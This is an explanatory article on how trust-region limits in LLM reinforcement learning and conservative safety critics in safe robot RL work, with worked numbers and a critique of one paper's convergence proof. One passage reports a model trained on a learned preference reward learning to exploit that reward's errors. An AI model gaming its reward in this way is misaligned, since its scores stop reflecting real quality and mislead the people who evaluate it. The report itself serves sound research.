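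GRPO (group relative policy optimization) keeps PPO's clipping but drops its separate value network. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight responses are correct, each token in those two gets an advantage of 1.73, and each token in the other six gets −0.58.

The average of |r − 1| over tokens sampled from the old policy is exactly twice the total variation distance between the old and new policies. PPO checks only the token it sampled, so *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes clipping as a trust region based on a noisy, single-sample estimate of that distance.

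### The classical bound for a long response

The penalty in the classical improvement bound contains 1/(1−γ)², which is infinite at γ = 1. A version for responses of at most T tokens avoids this problem. Let D be the largest total variation distance between the two policies' next-token probabilities in any context. As with mixtures, the bound on the chance that the policies have already written different text grows in proportion to t, the number of tokens so far, so the total penalty grows with the square of the response length. For rewards between 0 and 1,

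J(new) − J(old) ≥ first-order estimate − 2T(T−1)D²

Since D² is at most half the largest KL divergence at any token, the penalty is at most T(T−1) times that divergence. For 4,096 tokens and a divergence of 0.0001, Li, Liu and colleagues calculate a penalty of 1,677, although no policy can gain more than 1.

| Response length | Penalty at a KL divergence of 0.0001 | Divergence that brings the penalty down to 1 |
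|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.000001 |
| 4,096 | 1,677 | 0.00000006 |
| 16,384 | 26,842 | 0.000000004 |

The last length is the maximum response length in Qi and colleagues' largest runs.

### Tighter bounds and what they require

Li, Liu and colleagues tighten the bound because KL divergence adds up over tokens, while total variation distance grows at most with the square root of KL divergence. Their upper bound on the chance that the two policies have written different text after t tokens therefore grows like √t instead of t. Their other bounds also use the divergence between the two policies' distributions over whole responses, which can be small if the policies differ at only a few tokens. Qi and colleagues replace the largest distance with the average distance at each token. The table compares the penalties for 4,096 tokens, with Qi and colleagues' bound in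 the last row.

| Penalty | What it requires | Value |
|---|---|---|
| T(T−1) × KL | Largest token KL, 0.0001 | 1,677 |
| (4/3)·T^1.5 × KL | Largest token KL, 0.0001 | 35 |
| 2T·√(KL × whole-response KL) | Also a whole-response KL of 0.01 | 8.2 |
| 4T·D × whole-response distance | D of 0.005 and a whole-response distance of 0.05 | 4.1 |
| 4 × sum of average token distances | Average distance of 0.005 at every token | 82 |

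The second bound allows about 48 times as much divergence as the classical one before the penalty reaches 1. Li, Liu and colleagues call their guarantee the first non-vacuous one for long responses, but even a penalty of 4.1 exceeds the maximum reward. In that row, the whole-response distance of 0.05 already limits any change in average reward to 0.05, so the bound adds almost nothing.

The first four bounds also require the largest divergence over every context the model could reach, which can't be measured from a batch. Li, Liu and colleagues propose trust region masking, which discards a whole response if the divergence at any of its tokens exceeds a threshold. They acknowledge that the guarantee requires the divergence to stay within the threshold in every context, so it no longer applies once masking discards any response. Masking also discards long responses more often. If each token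 had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding the threshold, 90% of 1,000-token responses would survive, but only 19% of 16,384-token ones.

Qi and colleagues' bound is easier to apply because a developer can estimate average distances from the batch. It can limit how much an update might reduce performance, but it can never guarantee an improvement. With rewards between 0 and 1, the first-order estimate is at most twice the summed distances, while the penalty is four times that sum.

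### Rare tokens and exploration

Clipping limits the relative change in a token's probability, so a rare token can gain very little in absolute terms. *Beyond Euclidean Clipping* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this by comparing a token at probability 0.8 with one at 0.01. DAPO raises the upper limit on the probability ratio r from the standard 1.2 to 1.28. RIPO, the paper's own method, widens the allowed range in proportion to 1/√p for a token of probability p.

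| Limit | Highest new probability from 0.8 | Highest new probability from 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.96 | 0.012 |
| DAPO | 1 | 0.0128 |
| RIPO | 0.93 | 0.024 |

If every batch raised a rare token's probability by exactly the 20% limit, going from about 0.01 to 0.5 would take 22 batches. The token would also have to appear in each batch, which is unlikely while it is rare. A model that seldom writes "Wait" before checking its work could therefore be slow to learn the habit, even if it helps. By contrast, Qi and colleagues point out that PPO allows a token's probability to fall from 0.99 to 0.80, a ratio of 0.81, even though this update moves 19% of the total probability.

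Qi and colleagues tested whether this slows learning by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, on maths problems using GRPO with the higher upper limit. Removing the clipping only for tokens with a probability below 0.1 made training substantially faster. Most of the tokens that GRPO had clipped had a probability below 0.15. In a similar run with a 4B model, the most frequently clipped tokens included numbers, mathematical symbols and words such as "Wait" and "Since". They also included "the" and commas, so the list partly reflects which tokens are common.

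The link to exploration is less clear. Researchers usually measure exploration by entropy, which is high when the model spreads probability over many tokens. Removing only the upper limit for rare tokens kept entropy high but hardly sped up learning. Removing only the lower limit made learning much faster at first, but then entropy collapsed and the reward fell. Removing both worked best. In Qi and colleagues' five larger experiments, GRPO with the raised upper limit had too much entropy and still learned more slowly than their own method, so low entropy can't be the only reason clipping slows learning.

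DPPO blocks an update when a token's absolute probability has changed too much, typically by more than 0.15 or 0.2, or when a similar KL estimate is too high. In all five experiments, it learned faster than GRPO and reached higher final scores on AIME, a US maths competition. The models had 8 and 30 billion parameters. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* compares several ways of measuring policy change. The best version, which weights each token's KL contribution by its old probability, beat the standard limit by 50% on average in maths and 14% in coding.

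### Limits on tokens and on whole responses

Token-level limits can miss small changes that add up across a response. If each of 1,000 tokens has a ratio of 1.01, PPO clips none of them, even though the whole response has become about 21,000 times as probable. GSPO (group sequence policy optimization) computes one ratio for the response, the geometric mean of its token ratios, and clips all the tokens or none. Among recent models, DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5 use token-level clipping, while Ling-2.6 and Qwen-AgentWorld use GSPO, according to *EPIC* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

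GSPO uses a single ratio for the whole response, which can also discard useful information. If the policy has changed mainly near the end, GSPO may clip the early tokens too. EPIC gives each token the geometric mean of the ratios up to that point, so later changes don't affect earlier tokens. Its permitted range depends on the token's position and on the probability the old policy assigned to the text so far.

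Li, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, a mixture-of-experts model, with eight updates per batch. The scores are averages over four sets of competition maths problems and three training runs.

| Method | What it limits | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Each token | 28.7% |
| DAPO | Each token, with a higher upper limit | 35.5% |
| RIPO | Each token, with a wider range for rare tokens | 33.0% |
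| GSPO | The whole response | 32.8% |
| EPIC | The text up to each token | 39.3% |

In a separate comparison, GRPO with only the higher upper limit scored 34.0%, so the original limit was probably too tight. Making the training program reuse the subnetwork choices from generation raised the score to 36.4%, which suggests that the mismatch between the training and generation programs had also lowered GRPO's score.

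The researchers selected each run's best checkpoint using the same four problem sets, which probably inflates the scores and hides any later collapse. Such gains can also depend heavily on the setup. On AIME 2024, Cai and colleagues report that RIPO improves on GRPO by up to 60%, but in the EPIC experiment the improvement was 14%.

### Too tight, too loose and no limit at all

*TROLL* (Becker, Freymuth and colleagues, 2025) isolates the effect of tightness by varying the limit within a single method. Comparing different methods doesn't do this, because they measure policy change differently. The method keeps each token's distribution within a fixed KL divergence of the old one by replacing any distribution that goes too far with the nearest permitted one. Tightening the limit slowed training but didn't change the final success rate, while loosening it lowered that rate, probably because the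 updates were too large. The experiment used GRPO to train a Qwen3 model, identified as the 8B version in the main text but the 1.7B version in the figure caption.

TROLL also outperformed clipping in most comparisons while restricting roughly the same number of tokens. With GRPO on Qwen3-8B, the success rate on held-out maths problems was 64.0% with clipping and 69.1% with TROLL. With GSPO on the same model, it fell to zero with clipping but reached 70.6% with TROLL. With PPO on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, TROLL did slightly worse, with a final training success rate of 43.1% compared with 44.4% for clipping. Still, changing which updates a limit restricts can reduce how much it slows learning, even if the number of restricted updates stays the same.

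Li, Liu and colleagues found that a loose limit can make training unstable on Qwen3-8B-Base. Discarding responses in which any token's KL divergence exceeded 0.05 kept training stable, but a threshold of 0.1 failed. A limit on the average divergence worked at 0.001 and failed at 0.002. Combining the two looser limits worked. The 0.05 threshold is 500 times the divergence in their bound calculation, so training can be stable far beyond the range where the theory guarantees anything.

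With no limit on policy change, training often collapses even when the learning rate is very low. Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5B model on 1,460 maths problems that it could already solve some of the time, so a stable method should eventually solve them all. Two methods without a trust region improved and then collapsed, while DPPO came close to a perfect score. Adding one narrow restriction stabilised an unlimited method. The restriction blocked an update only if the advantage was negative and the sampled token's probability had fallen by at least 0.5. These were at most 0.5% of all updates. A threshold of 0.8 didn't prevent the collapse.

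Clipping can also fail to limit policy change. If the learner makes only one update per batch, the old and new policies are identical when it computes the gradient, so every ratio is 1 and GRPO never clips. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, tested this with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on Countdown, a task in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. With one update per batch, GRPO improved at first but collapsed within 800 steps, whereas it remained stable with two.

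Their alternative, LGPO, skips a response if the geometric mean of its token probabilities exceeds about 0.86. Training with LGPO remained stable with one update per batch. Skipping the same share of responses at random led to a collapse within 100 steps, so the stability depended on which responses LGPO skipped. Training also collapsed if LGPO skipped only the high-probability responses with positive advantages. Like Qi and colleagues' result, this suggests that penalising high-probability tokens is dangerous. A wrong answer gives every token in the response a negative advantage, including those in correct steps.

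LGPO was stable with little loss of performance. In runs with several updates per batch, where GRPO was also stable, LGPO's average score on four maths tests was 26.0% compared with GRPO's 25.5% for the 3B model, and 34.0% compared with 33.0% for a 1.5B model. Each epoch took 2.85 hours instead of 3.37, because LGPO doesn't have to recompute the old policy's probabilities.

Some methods don't need an explicit limit. Zhang and colleagues also removed clipping from Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide advantages by their standard deviation, and training remained stable for all 300 steps of the test. They attribute this to Dr. GRPO's smaller updates.

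### Staying close to a reference model

All the limits so far compare the new policy with a recent one. That recent policy changes with each batch, so many small steps can still take the model far from where it started. Some developers also subtract a penalty of κ times the KL divergence from a fixed reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning. This penalty changes the policy that training converges to.

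With the penalty, the best policy multiplies the reference model's probability of each response by exp(reward/κ) and rescales the results to sum to 1. For rewards of 0 and 1, the odds of a correct answer rise by a factor of exp(1/κ). Suppose the reference model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts. With κ = 1, the best policy solves it only 0.27% of the time. The rate rises to 96% with κ = 0.1 and to nearly 100% with κ = 0.001.

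The penalty can make training converge faster without making the model learn faster. Suppose a model has only two possible responses to a prompt, one correct and one wrong, and starts with a 50% chance of giving each, the same as the reference model. Training adjusts the log-odds of the correct response by gradient ascent with a step size of 0.01.

| κ | Ceiling | Updates to get within 1 point | Updates to get within 0.1 points | Success rate after 1,400 updates |
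|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10,800 | 101,000 | 91% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 1,400 | 2,500 | 72% |

Without the penalty, the gradient vanishes as the success rate approaches 100%, and the number of updates grows like 1/ε. With the penalty, the optimum lies where the gradient still responds strongly to changes in the log-odds, so convergence is geometric. But the model without the penalty has the higher success rate from the second update onwards. The first update is the same for both models because they start at the reference model, where the penalty has no gradient. The penalised model converges sooner only because its optimum is closer to the reference model and it avoids the region where progress is slowest.

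In the Countdown experiment with one update per batch, Zhang and colleagues found that GRPO's reward fell to zero around step 900 despite a penalty with κ = 0.001. They tested no other value of κ for GRPO, so a stronger penalty might have worked. A sufficiently strong penalty did prevent collapse in a simpler method without ratios or clipping. They omitted the penalty from their main experiments because learning to reason often requires moving far from the initial model.

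A lower reward ceiling may be worth accepting when the reward is unreliable. Qi and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with rewards from a second model that predicts human preferences. After 150 steps, DPPO had reached a reward of 51.3, against 36.7 for GRPO. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a separate test of response quality, was 80.9%, against 77.1% for GRPO. By step 450, DPPO's reward had risen to 70.3, but the later checkpoints scored lower on AlpacaEval because the model had learned to exploit errors in the predicted preferences. In such a case, a penalty that stops the reward from rising further could leave the model with better responses.

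## A safety critic that overestimates danger

Unlike a cap on policy change, a safety critic estimates each action's risk of failure, such as a robot falling. Early estimates are unreliable, and if the critic underestimates a danger, the robot may take an action that makes it fall. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) therefore trained a critic to overestimate risk. This should reduce falls, but it can also block safe actions that the robot needs to try in order to improve.

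CSC needs only one safety signal, which is 1 if the robot has just failed and 0 otherwise. A failure ends the episode. The method doesn't need a map of dangerous states or a trusted fallback policy. The robot still has to fail a few times so that the critic has failures to learn from.

### How the penalty raises the estimates

The critic is a neural network whose output Q_C(s, a) estimates the probability that the robot will fail if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Training minimises

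½ × average of (Q_C − target)² + ν × (average Q_C over recorded actions − average Q_C over the policy's actions)

The squared error is standard, with a target of 1 if the action led straight to failure and otherwise γ times the critic's estimate for the next step. The penalty, with weight ν, comes from conservative Q-learning, a method for learning from fixed data. Its sign is reversed here, so it raises the estimates for actions the policy would take now and lowers them for recorded actions.

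If the critic could set each estimate separately, the loss would be smallest at

Q_C = target + ν × (policy's probability of the action / its share of the record − 1)

The critic exaggerates the risk of whatever the policy does more often than it used to. Suppose that in some posture the policy takes a long stride 20% of the time, but long strides make up only 10% of the recorded actions. With the weight used in the experiments, ν = 0.5, the penalty adds 0.5 to the estimated failure probability of a long stride and subtracts about 0.06 from the estimates for the other actions. The average estimate over the policy's own choices rises by about 0.06. If the policy took each action as often as it appears in the record, the penalty would change nothing.

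### Which actions the robot may take

Before each step, the robot draws an action from its policy and takes it only if Q_C is at most

(1−γ) × (χ − failure rate in the previous round of episodes)

Otherwise it draws again, up to 100 times. If no draw passes, it takes the one with the lowest estimate.

This threshold is very strict. It is 0.0002 when γ = 0.99, the failure limit is 0.05 and the previous failure rate is 0.03. Discounting lowers the policy's average failure probability at the start of an episode from 0.03 to about 0.006, if failures occur evenly over the 500 steps of each episode in the experiments. This is still 30 times the threshold, so even a perfectly accurate critic would reject the policy's typical action at the start of an episode. The test compares an action's total risk with the threshold, although the constraint only requires the extra risk to be small.

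When no action passes, the robot may behave very differently from its policy. Suppose the policy selects a long stride 97% of the time and a short step 3% of the time, and the critic rates the short step as slightly safer. The short step has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100 draws, and the robot takes it whenever it appears. The robot then collects hardly any data on the long stride, even though its policy selects that action most often.

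### The policy update and its guarantee

After each round, CSC updates the policy within a trust region δ, much as trust region policy optimization does, but adds the condition

old failure rate + (average failure advantage of the new policy's actions)/(1−γ) ≤ χ

The failure advantage is how much an action raises the probability of failure above the policy's average. The critic estimates it, and a Lagrange multiplier λ enforces the condition. If an update would leave the trust region, the program shortens the step up to 20 times. If the update is still outside the region, the program keeps the old policy.

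Theorem 1 in the paper states that, with high probability, each new policy fails with probability at most

χ + sampling error − Δ/(1−γ) + √(2δ)γM/(1−γ)²

Here Δ is the average amount by which the critic overestimates the failure advantage, and M is the new policy's largest expected failure advantage in any state. The last column of the table uses γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the settings in the paper's appendix.

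| Term | What it accounts for | Size |
|---|---|---|
| χ | The failure limit | 0.03 |
| Sampling error | Error in the old policy's measured failure rate | Shrinks with more data |
| −Δ/(1−γ) | The critic's overestimation | −200 at most |
| √(2δ)γM/(1−γ)² | Drift, within the trust region, into states the old data hardly cover | Up to 2,800 |

Overestimation lowers the bound because the update keeps the estimated failure rate below χ, and the true rate should be lower than the estimate. The trust-region term has the same form as the permitted loss of reward in constrained policy optimization, with failures in place of reward.

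### Can the critic overestimate enough?

For the bound to stay below χ, overestimation has to outweigh the trust-region term. Bharadhwaj and colleagues take M at its worst-case value of 2 and derive the condition

Δ > 2√(2δ)γ/(1−γ)

plus a small allowance for sampling error. At their settings, the right-hand side is 28. But they also cap the critic's output at 1. If the estimated and true failure probabilities both lie between 0 and 1, the estimated and true advantages lie between −1 and 1, so the critic cannot overestimate an advantage by more than 2. Even at that maximum, the theorem only limits the probability of failure to about 2,600. The paper doesn't make this comparison, but it follows directly from the paper's own settings.

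The next table gives the overestimation needed at δ = 0.01 and the largest δ for which an overestimation of 2 would be enough, ignoring sampling error.

| γ | Overestimation needed at δ = 0.01 | Largest workable δ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.5 | 0.006 |
| 0.99 | 28 | 0.00005 |
| 0.999 | 283 | 0.0000005 |

At γ = 0.99, the trust region would have to be about 200 times smaller than the one in the experiments. The critic would also have to be as wrong as possible, which would make it useless for choosing actions. With a more reasonable overestimation of 0.1, δ would have to be about 10⁻⁷, and the policy could hardly change.

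The actual M may be far below its worst case, and at these settings Δ only has to exceed 14 times the actual M. If the new policy's actions change the failure probability by at most 0.01 on average in every state, an overestimation above 0.14 is enough. But the designer can't calculate M beforehand, because it depends on the policy that the update produces. Theorem 1 therefore gives no usable guarantee at these settings, although the robot may still fail less often than χ allows.

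A very large penalty weight would make the critic greatly overestimate danger. Bharadhwaj and colleagues note that such a critic might reject every action, so the robot would stop moving and training would never finish. The limit of 100 draws prevents this, but they acknowledge that it also lets the robot break the safety constraint early in training.

### Total failures during training

With a fixed limit, failures can continue at the same rate for as long as training lasts. Theorem 3 bounds the total number of failures when the limit instead shrinks like 1/√t, where t is the number of policy updates and one episode follows each update. Over T time steps, the total is then at most of order √(SAT), where S is the number of states and A is the number of actions.

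The square root comes from adding up the limits, since 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√t is about 2√t. With χ = 1/√t, the limits add up to about 200 failures over 10,000 episodes and 2,000 over a million. A constant limit of 0.03 would allow 300 and 30,000.

The proof drops the overestimation and trust-region terms, which is valid only if overestimation is the larger of the two. The experimental settings can't guarantee this condition. If it doesn't hold, each update can add a fixed amount to the bound, which then grows in proportion to the number of updates. The theorem also can't hold for a robot that falls in 1% of episodes even with its safest gait, because the limit would drop below that rate after 10,000 episodes and no policy could meet it.

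Even if the theorem applies, its bound may take a long time to become informative. If the unspecified constant is 1, a robot with 1,000 states, 10 actions and 500-step episodes needs 2.5 billion steps before √(SAT) falls below the number of episodes. Until then, the bound doesn't rule out a failure in every episode.

### Fewer failures at comparable reward

The experiments provide better evidence for CSC than the theorems do. Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested it on five simulated tasks with four random seeds each. In two tasks, a point-shaped agent or a car had to reach a goal without spending too long in traps. In two others, a robot arm pushed a block without toppling it or moving it outside a boundary. In the last, a four-legged robot had to walk without falling, starting from a policy that already enabled it to stand.

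"Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration" compares CSC with ordinary trust region policy optimization, the same method with a penalty of 10 for each failure, and constrained policy optimization. A fourth baseline uses 20 safety critics to measure uncertainty, without deliberately raising their estimates of danger. The failure limit is 0.03, although the appendix gives 0.05 for the full set of results.

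CSC reduced the failure rate by up to 50% compared with earlier safe-exploration methods, and its reward grew about as fast as the unconstrained method's, or faster. Constrained policy optimization and the 20-critic method also eventually reached almost zero failures, but CSC got there much earlier. In these tasks, failure ends the episode and the agent receives no further reward, so avoiding failure can also raise the reward. This may be why the extra caution didn't visibly slow reward growth.

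The deliberate overestimation may not have been the main reason for the improvement. Penalty weights of 0.05, 0.5 and 5 gave nearly the same performance. The action filter, the multiplier or the trust region might account for much of the gain.

A separate experiment varied only χ, so it shows the effect of strictness more directly. Stricter limits led to fewer failures per episode but slower reward growth. At χ = 0, the robot still failed quite a few times early in training, which Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute to errors in the untrained critic. A limit of zero makes the threshold zero or negative, so the robot usually has to take the least risky of its 100 draws, and early on the critic can't reliably tell which draw that is. The average failure rate fell below the specified limit after about 500 episodes.

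In the car task, the researchers also substantially reduced failures by giving the learner 1,000 recorded steps, labelled safe or unsafe, before training began.

### How an overestimate can last

A robot tends to correct an underestimate of danger, because it tries the action, falls and records the failure, but it may never correct an overestimate. Suppose a long stride leads to a fall 1% of the time, but the robot happens to fall once in its first ten attempts, which has about a 10% chance of happening. The critic now estimates the risk at 10%. If the robot rejects any action with an estimated risk above 5%, it won't take the ninety more long strides without a fall that would bring the estimate down to 1%.

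CSC's penalty can make this worse. Suppose the policy still proposes the long stride half the time, but the filter blocks it so often that its share of the record falls to 5%. At ν = 0.5, the penalty would then add 4.5 to the estimate, pushing it to the cap of 1. The penalty shrinks only if the policy proposes the stride less often or the robot takes it. A neural network can partly avoid this problem by learning from similar actions in similar postures.

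In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) showed a related problem in agents without an action filter. They trained DQN agents to cross a small island in a grid world, where stepping into water ended the episode with a penalty. After early failures, the standard agent gave low values to both risky and safe squares. It eventually moved back and forth between two or three squares near the start until time ran out. An agent that also received its distance to the nearest water explored more of the island and learned to reach the goal.

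Their own method, SRPL, learns similar information from experience. A second network predicts how many steps each state is from danger, and the policy receives this prediction as an extra input. Better information about danger can reduce both failures and lost reward. On a task where a robot hand turns a pen, adding SRPL to constrained policy optimization raised the average return from 4,154 to 7,176 and cut the number of drops during training from 6,667 to 4,797. On two navigation tasks, CSC was safer than a competing method but earned less reward, and adding SRPL made CSC learn faster.

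Too little exploration can also stop the set of known safe states from growing. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) tested exploration bonuses of different sizes and found that regret was lowest at an intermediate value. With a smaller bonus, the agent failed to expand the safe set, and with a larger one it spent too much of its training exploring.

Failure counts alone don't reveal this kind of overcaution. In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) also counted how often a simulated car failed to finish its route within 60 seconds. When reward and safety conflict, their method, COX-Q, looks for changes to the car's actions that improve one without worsening the other, according to its estimates. In 2,000 overtaking tests, COX-Q had 99 collisions and no timeouts, while another method, TQC-ORAC, had 97 collisions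 and 887 timeouts. COX-Q also had about half as many collisions and off-road incidents during training, 1,665 against 3,215. The researchers trained each method only once, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

### A safety margin that shrinks with more data

Removing the safety margin altogether isn't a good solution. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, show that without one, the policy update favours actions whose cost the critic happens to underestimate, and the policy then breaks the limit. Their method, CAL, trains several cost critics from different starting weights and uses

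estimated cost = average of the critics + k × their standard deviation

Suppose the cost limit is 10, k is 2 and a gait has a true cost of 8. If the critics average 8 with a standard deviation of 3, the estimate is 8 + 2 × 3 = 14 and the gait appears to break the limit. Once the standard deviation falls to 0.5, the estimate is 8 + 2 × 0.5 = 9 and the robot can use the gait.

The critics will agree more closely only if the robot collects enough data near the limit. CAL encourages this by replacing the multiplier λ in the policy update with

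max(0, λ + g × (estimated cost − limit))

where g is a positive constant. The price of cost rises as soon as the estimate exceeds the limit and falls as soon as it drops below, without waiting for λ to adjust. The policy therefore stays near the limit instead of swinging between overly risky and overly cautious behaviour. In two test tasks, CAL with k = 0.5 broke the limit less during training than a version with k = 2 and no such adjustment.

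Across nine simulated tasks, CAL used 100,000 to 500,000 samples to reach a reward comparable to the best that on-policy methods achieved with 5 million. On-policy methods learn only from the current policy's data. CAL's gain is per sample, not per update, because it updates its networks 20 times for each sample on most tasks. Raising k too far limited the reward, while k = 0 left the final policy above the limit in two of three tasks. A larger g made training steadier but slowed reward growth.

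Wu and colleagues also tested CAL on a real advertising platform, where it placed bids for 47,244 advertisers over four weeks and could update its policy only once a week. Advertisers' total payments, which the platform wanted to maximise, were about twice those under the next-best method. The share of cases that missed the advertiser's target return fell from 31% in the first week to 17% in the fourth. In most weeks, this share was similar to or lower than that of the other methods.

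### Collecting more data only when it is needed

A method can also waste data by repeatedly overshooting the cost limit and then correcting. CRPO, an earlier method, optimizes only cost when the policy exceeds the limit and only reward otherwise. Gu, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Efficiency of Safe Reinforcement Learning via Sample Manipulation*, found that CRPO spent only 35.6% of its updates on reward. Their method, ESPO, optimizes both together when the cost is close to the limit, and 99.4% of its updates were at least partly for reward.

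ESPO also varies how much data it collects for each update. Near the limit, it checks whether the changes that would raise reward conflict with those that would reduce cost. It collects more samples if they conflict and fewer if they don't.

| Task | Samples, ESPO | Samples, other methods | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 5.7 million | 8 million | 29% |
| Walker | 6.2 million | 8 million | 23% |
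| Humanoid standing up | 5.1 million | 8 million | 36% |
| Hopper | 7.3 million | 10 million | 27% |
| Ant | 7.6 million | 10 million | 24% |

Gu and colleagues report better rewards than the other methods and a 21–38% reduction in training time. But the table compares the samples used in whole training runs, not the samples each method needed to reach the same reward, so it doesn't directly measure improvement per sample.

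### Cautious about safety, less so about reward

Many methods lower their estimates of both reward and safety by a margin to allow for uncertainty. Li, Zanger and colleagues (2026), in *COP-Q*, argue that applying the two margins separately can be too cautious. If critics that give low safety estimates tend to give high reward estimates, the two estimates are unlikely to be too high at once. COP-Q therefore keeps the full safety margin but adjusts the reward margin for this correlation. With equal weights on reward and safety and a correlation of −0.41, the safety margin stays at 0.71 standard deviations, while the reward margin falls from 0.71 to 0.36.

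The experiments used four simulated robots and ten random seeds. The table gives the average number of falls in 1,000 test episodes after training.

| Robot | Correlation | Falls with separate margins | Falls with COP-Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | −0.41 | 912 | 31 |
| Hopper | −0.13 | 16 | 7 |
| Walker | −0.07 | 19 | 13 |
| Ant | −0.05 | 22 | 23 |

The humanoid, which had the strongest negative correlation, improved the most. Less pessimism about reward made it learn faster, and the final policy was much better at staying upright. Pessimism about only the sum of reward and safety didn't work, since the humanoid then fell in 968 episodes.

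In navigation tasks with a cost limit of 10, CAL ended up with almost no cost but much less reward than COP-Q. The experiment gave every off-policy method only one network update per sample, whereas CAL normally makes 20, so CAL might have achieved more reward with its usual setting.

These improvements may not carry over to CSC's setting, where the only safety information is whether the robot has failed. In the humanoid experiment, COP-Q's safety signal also included forward speed. With only a survival signal, COP-Q was no safer than using separate margins, and training became unstable for the hopper and humanoid. Critics can also underestimate danger when safety signals are rare. Li, Kooij and Spaan found this early in training on navigation tasks with rare costs, where the agents exceeded the cost limit. They concluded that this underestimation was a bigger obstacle than the way the agents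 explored.

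## Does a stricter failure limit slow convergence? The safety-critic theorem examined

In the CSC experiments, reward grew more slowly under a stricter failure limit χ. Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove a theorem that seems to explain this. They conclude from it that a lower χ slows convergence, but that CSC is asymptotically no worse than standard reinforcement learning, so its gap to the optimum should still shrink like 1/T after T updates.

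A line-by-line check of the appendix supports neither conclusion. The errors described below are inferred from the paper's equations, not taken from published corrections. A stricter limit can still slow a constrained learner, but through the multiplier and the step size rather than the term identified in the theorem.

### What the theorem states

Theorem 2 starts from the bound for ordinary natural policy gradient with A actions and step size η:

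log(A)/(ηT) + 1/((1−γ)²T)

It keeps both terms and adds a third:

K × (λ₀ + λ₁ + … + λ_{T−1})/(ηT)

Here λ_t is the Lagrange multiplier at update t, and

K = (1−χ) + (1 − 2Δ/(1−γ)) + 2 × sampling error

where Δ is again the critic's overestimation of the failure advantage. If Δ is as large as the failure guarantee requires, the paper simplifies this to

K ≤ (1−χ) + 4√(2δ)γ/(1−γ)²

The first conclusion comes from the quantity 1−χ, which grows as χ falls. The second comes from the claim that the sum of the multipliers is bounded, which would make the third term shrink like 1/T too.

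Even if the formula is correct, the strictness of the failure limit χ barely affects K at the paper's settings. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the trust-region part of K is about 5,600. Tightening χ from 0.05 to 0.01 raises K from 5,601.24 to 5,601.28.

The theorem also covers a simpler algorithm than the one in the experiments. The proof assumes a separate parameter for every state and action, and it replaces the trust-region step with a natural gradient step, which the paper calls almost equivalent when η is small.

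### Where the (1−χ) comes from

In the proof, each update multiplies an action's probability by exp(η × (reward advantage − λ × failure advantage)/(1−γ)) and rescales. The performance difference lemma gives the reward gap at update t as the average reward advantage of the best permitted policy's actions, divided by 1−γ. The proof splits that advantage into two parts, (reward advantage − λ × failure advantage) and λ × failure advantage. The first part is meant to yield the two standard terms, and the second yields the third term.

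The same lemma gives the remainder exactly. If F_t is the current policy's probability of failure (with later failures discounted) and F* is the best permitted policy's, the remainder is

λ_t × (F* − F_t)

Since F* is at most χ, the remainder is at most λ_t × χ. For fixed multipliers, lowering χ lowers this bound.

The proof instead writes the remainder as the difference between two averages, derives an upper bound of χ + sampling error − Δ/(1−γ) for each, and then bounds their difference by twice that amount. The last step is invalid because, for example, 0.05 and −0.95 are both at most 0.05 but differ by 1. The derivation also loses a factor of η, so the theorem divides the sum of the multipliers by ηT instead of T.

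At this point the bound contains 2χ, which still falls as the limit gets stricter. The proof then replaces 2χ with the larger number 2−χ, written as (1−χ) + 1.

| Failure limit χ | 2χ, as derived | 2−χ, as used in the theorem |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.99 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 1.95 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 1.80 |

Substituting 2−χ keeps the upper bound valid when χ is below 2/3, because 2−χ is then larger than the number it replaces. But the substitution reverses the effect of χ, so the theorem's slower convergence under stricter limits comes from this loose inequality.

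### A sign error and a bound below zero

The trust-region part of K has the wrong sign in the theorem. K contains −2Δ/(1−γ), and the failure guarantee requires Δ to exceed 2√(2δ)γ/(1−γ). Substituting that minimum gives −4√(2δ)γ/(1−γ)², but the theorem gives this term a plus sign. The simplification also drops the second 1 in K.

With the minus sign, K is about −5,598 at the paper's settings and χ = 0.05. The appendix appears to use this version, since it describes the third term as negative for any δ above 10⁻⁸. It concludes that the constrained problem can have a better convergence rate than the unconstrained one.

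A negative term leads to a contradiction. With ten actions, η = 1 and an average multiplier of 0.1, the bound puts the reward gap below zero after 18 updates, so the learner would have to earn more than the best policy within the failure limit. But the same condition on Δ is supposed to keep every policy within that limit, so none can earn more than the best one.

The bound also improves when the critic exaggerates the risk of failure, because a larger Δ always lowers it. Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge this but treat it only as a practical problem, because the robot might stop acting. A robot that never acts doesn't learn faster, so the problem is in the bound itself.

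### The multiplier does not have to fall

The claim that the third term vanishes rests on a one-sentence argument that the multipliers' sum is bounded because λ "strictly decreases during gradient descent updates". But gradient descent lowers the function being minimised, not necessarily the variable. Here λ rises whenever the failure rate exceeds χ and falls only when the rate is below χ. The appendix also prints the update with its sign reversed, so that exceeding the limit would reduce the penalty for failures.

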